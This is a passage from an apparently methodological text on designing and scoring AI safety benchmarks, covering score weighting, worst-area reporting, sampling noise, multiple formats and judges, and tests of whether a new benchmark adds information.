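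Anyone who still wants an overall score has to choose weights, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to justify them. A plain average gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones. Weighted by how often people make these requests, those rates become about 11 and 69 failures per million queries. But the weighted figures could make self-harm look unimportant, because they measure how often failures happen, not how much damage each one does. Yu and colleagues therefore propose judging severity separately, using an established scale where one exists.

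An evaluator should also report the score for the worst area alongside the mean. The model in the SORRY-Bench example, which complied with every request about one kind of harm, would score zero in that area despite its high average.

The worst score is also the one that bad luck affects most. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% in all twenty areas. With ten prompts per area, there is a 77% chance that at least one area will score 70% or lower. With 100 prompts per area, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. An evaluator can retest the worst area with new prompts before drawing conclusions. The worst score also depends on how finely the plan divides the areas, so it is comparable only between models tested on the same suite.

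### Using more than one format and judge

Bean and colleagues advise builders to check how much the answer format affects performance. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on two of the benchmarks. Testing each construct in at least two formats reveals such effects. Multiple-choice questions take little work to score, but they are easier to game and rarely resemble real use. Free answers are more realistic but need a judge to score them.

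The formats should differ in more than small details. In Hung's study, answers to a forced choice correlated at 0.99 with models' predictions of that same choice, but at −0.29 with a format that offered points for accepting an unwanted outcome. An evaluator who used only the forced choice and the predictions would have seen almost perfect agreement. Two formats can reveal a problem but are too few to estimate its size accurately.

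Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of the scoring prompt would cut the standard error of the AILuminate score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using five wordings and repeating every test eight times would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot first to find the largest source of error. Like alpha, though, this method can't detect missing content, as Messing acknowledges.

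### Testing whether a new benchmark adds anything

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend testing whether a new benchmark measures anything that the existing suite doesn't. Few builders seem to check this, since only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare their benchmark with others on a similar subject.

One way to measure what a new benchmark adds to a suite is to run it on models that already have scores for the rest of the suite, and predict its results from those scores. The predictions should be for models not used to fit the formula. Suppose a new privacy benchmark has a reliability of 0.90, and the existing scores predict 60% of its variance. About 30% of its variance is then reliable but not predicted by the existing scores. If the existing scores predicted nearly 90%, the benchmark would add almost nothing to the ranking of current models.

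The test takes little work when earlier scores are public, as they are for the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. But it requires dozens of models, preferably from many developers. The new variance may also come from an unusual format or judge rather than the new content, so the benchmark should share a format with at least part of the suite. A benchmark that fails the test may still be worth keeping if it covers a serious hazard.

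### Areas that nobody has named

No quota can include an area that is missing from the plan, and G doesn't account for such areas unless they resemble the ones in the suite. Builders tend to start with risks that are familiar and easy to test, so the missing areas may well be different. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list every unknown risk. They recommend open-ended searches instead, such as simulations with many interacting agents, and a public channel where outside testers can submit failures and receive credit. These searches take more skilled work than a fixed test, and their results are harder to compare between models.

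When a search or a real incident reveals a new area, evaluators can write items for it, run them on models that already have scores, and check whether the old average predicts the new results. This is a more demanding test of generalization than any calculation from the original items, because the builders hadn't thought of the area when they wrote the suite.
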